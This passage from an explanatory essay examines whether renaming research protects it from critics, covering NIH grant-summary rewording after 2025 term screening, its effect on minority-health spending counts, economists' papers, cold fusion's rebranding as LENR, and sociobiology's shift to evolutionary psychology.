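Xie and colleagues also found that 22.8% of the flagged awards issued before the change of president in January 2025 had altered summaries, so someone must have revised the text after the award. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* reports that the rate of diversity-related words among 17,701 new NIH grants halved between October and November 2024, far too quickly for researchers to have written new proposals and had them reviewed. Revisions made after the award may help explain that drop.

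### Did rewording protect the grants?

Rewording grant summaries probably released some money. Among awards the NIH renewed on time, 27.8% of flagged summaries lost all the screened words, compared with 54.6% among those renewed more than 90 days late. We would expect this difference if officials were holding payments until researchers agreed to new wording. But every award in the comparison kept its funding, so Xie and colleagues cannot say how many would have lost it by refusing. A fair test would need similar grants whose researchers refused to change the text.

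Rewording protected grants much less when officials objected to the people under study. Grant Witness, which tracks terminated grants, at some point listed 46.7% of the awards that named sexual and gender minorities as terminated, compared with 4.8% of all awards. After adjusting for the number of flagged words, the NIH institute and the type of grant, awards naming these groups were 37.8 percentage points more likely to be listed. The difference was 3.2 points for awards naming Hispanic people and close to zero for those naming Black people.

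Careful wording also may not be the main reason that some awards naming sexual and gender minorities survived. About 15% continued after the term was removed, but about 21% continued with it still in place. By March 2026, after a series of lawsuits, Grant Witness listed another 36% as terminated but possibly reinstated, so litigation may have saved more of this research than safer wording did.

Researchers who reword in advance also have to guess which terms to avoid. In December 2025 the NIH introduced software to search applications for problem terms. In 27unihted's *Fact Check, Part 3*, current and former NIH staff say that the software flagged "African American" and "Asian American" for a time, and that the agency later removed many such terms from the list. They advise researchers to write what the science requires and negotiate afterwards. In R&D World's *NIH employees warn of institutionalized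 destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration*, NIH official Jenna Norton says that researchers who omit necessary terms from proposals often fail to explain their aims, which reviewers still have to judge.

A new name also won't hide researchers from a critic who tracks them individually. Leif Rasmussen, who analyses NSF grants, told the Washington Free Beacon (*Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*) that applicants might be pursuing the same "ideologically tilted research" without the old language. He planned to check this by following individual scientists who had held such grants.

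### What disappeared along with the words

The rewording lowered the NIH's count of its spending on minority health research, which the researchers may not have foreseen. The NIH uses software that scans the text of its awards to calculate its spending on each subject. Among continuing projects in the minority health category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it. Only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group stayed, although the projects kept their funding. The NIH's published total for minority health fell from $2.6 billion to $1.9 billion in a year. In the awards that Xie and colleagues could follow, about a fifth of the fall came from continuing projects whose summaries no longer named a group. The count therefore exaggerated the decline, much as keyword counts may have exaggerated the growth of nanotechnology.

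Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a group's name and found that the stated aims had also changed in 49 of them. It is harder to establish whether the researchers then did anything different in the clinic. For a few projects, a trial still listed as active suggests that the original work went on.

Economists seem to have changed their papers without being asked. For *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 and compared American universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those that depend on it less. After news of the flagged words spread in early 2025, the share of papers using one of them in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the dependent universities. The fall also appeared in papers that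 didn't acknowledge federal money.

About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned one of these subjects. Rohner and colleagues take this as a sign that some economists changed topic as well as vocabulary. That seems likely, but their measure counts a paper only if it contains a flagged word, so an economist who kept the same topic but used safer language would look much like one who had changed topic.

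### Cold fusion and "low-energy nuclear reactions"

Nobody has counted how often critics see through a new name. The well-known cases are a biased sample, because a field whose new name fooled every critic would not appear in a list of fields that tried to escape their reputation. Cold fusion is still a useful case because the same government department reviewed it under both names.

In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two chemists at the University of Utah, announced that a palladium electrode in heavy water gave off more heat than chemistry could explain. They attributed the heat to nuclear fusion at room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and physicists pointed out that fusion on that scale should have produced lethal radiation. In November a Department of Energy panel found the evidence unpersuasive and opposed any special programme,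 but it was open to modest support for well-designed experiments.

The researchers who carried on increasingly called their subject "low-energy nuclear reactions", or LENR. This removed the term "cold fusion" from their proposals, but some also had a scientific reason, since they thought that whatever happened in the metal was not fusion. In 2004 they persuaded the department to look again, and it used the new name in the title of its report. Its reviewers had fifteen more years of experiments to consider, but they reached much the same conclusions as the 1989 panel and again said that agencies should consider good individual proposals.

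More money came in February 2023, when ARPA-E, the department's agency for risky energy research, announced $10 million for eight LENR projects at institutions including MIT, Stanford and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Researchers could not get funding without rigorous results, which they could not produce without funding, and ARPA-E wanted to end this stalemate. The grants gave the subject some official standing, but they were small by the agency's standards, and ARPA-E was paying to find out whether there was any effect.

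The new name may not deserve the credit, although it is certainly easier for an official to defend. Google had already spent about $10 million on the same question between 2015 and 2019, and the scientists it paid called the subject "cold fusion" in the title of their *Nature* article. They found no evidence of the original effect, but their careful work made it more respectable to ask the question under either name. Believers never entirely dropped the old name, and their main conference still uses the initials ICCF, from "International Conference on Cold Fusion".

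### Sociobiology and evolutionary psychology

Critics of sociobiology had political objections as well as scientific ones. In 1975 the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson published *Sociobiology*, which was mostly about how evolution shapes the social behaviour of animals but ended with a chapter on people. A group that included his Harvard colleagues Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin replied that such theories had helped to justify eugenics and made existing inequalities look natural. At a scientific meeting in 1978, protesters poured water over Wilson's head.

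By the early 1990s many researchers who studied the evolution of human behaviour were calling their field "evolutionary psychology" instead of "sociobiology". The change was partly substantive. Human sociobiologists had often asked whether a custom helped people leave more descendants. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two leaders of the newer approach, thought that was the wrong question, because evolution had shaped the mind for conditions that no longer exist. For example, a taste for sugar helped people when ripe fruit was scarce, but now it can contribute to diabetes. Cosmides and Tooby wanted to identify the mental mechanisms that evolution had produced.

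This led to different experiments. In one, Cosmides used a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule has been broken. Typically fewer than a quarter get it right when the rule is about letters and numbers, but about three-quarters do when the rule is that somebody must earn a benefit, so that breaking it is cheating. Cosmides argued that people have an evolved ability to detect cheating. Other psychologists have explained the result without such an ability. Whoever is right, Wilson's book had not raised this dispute about reasoning.

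Critics of sociobiology went on to attack evolutionary psychology despite the new name. In 1997 Gould criticized evolutionary psychology for telling untestable stories about prehistory, a complaint he had made about sociobiology twenty years before. In 2000 Hilary and Steven Rose edited *Alas, Poor Darwin*, a collection of arguments against evolutionary psychology. Steven Rose had written a book against sociobiology with Lewontin in 1984. Wilson agreed with the critics on one point, that evolutionary psychology was human sociobiology under another name.

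Evolutionary psychology gained textbooks and a place in psychology departments that human sociobiology had never had. The new name identified the subject as part of psychology, but it arrived together with new experiments that gave psychologists research to do. Researchers who still preferred to count descendants mostly worked under the name "human behavioural ecology" instead.

In 1997 the journal *Ethology and Sociobiology* became *Evolution and Human Behavior*. Biologists who study ants and birds had less reason to drop the word "sociobiology", and their journal *Behavioral Ecology and Sociobiology*, founded in 1976, has kept its name.
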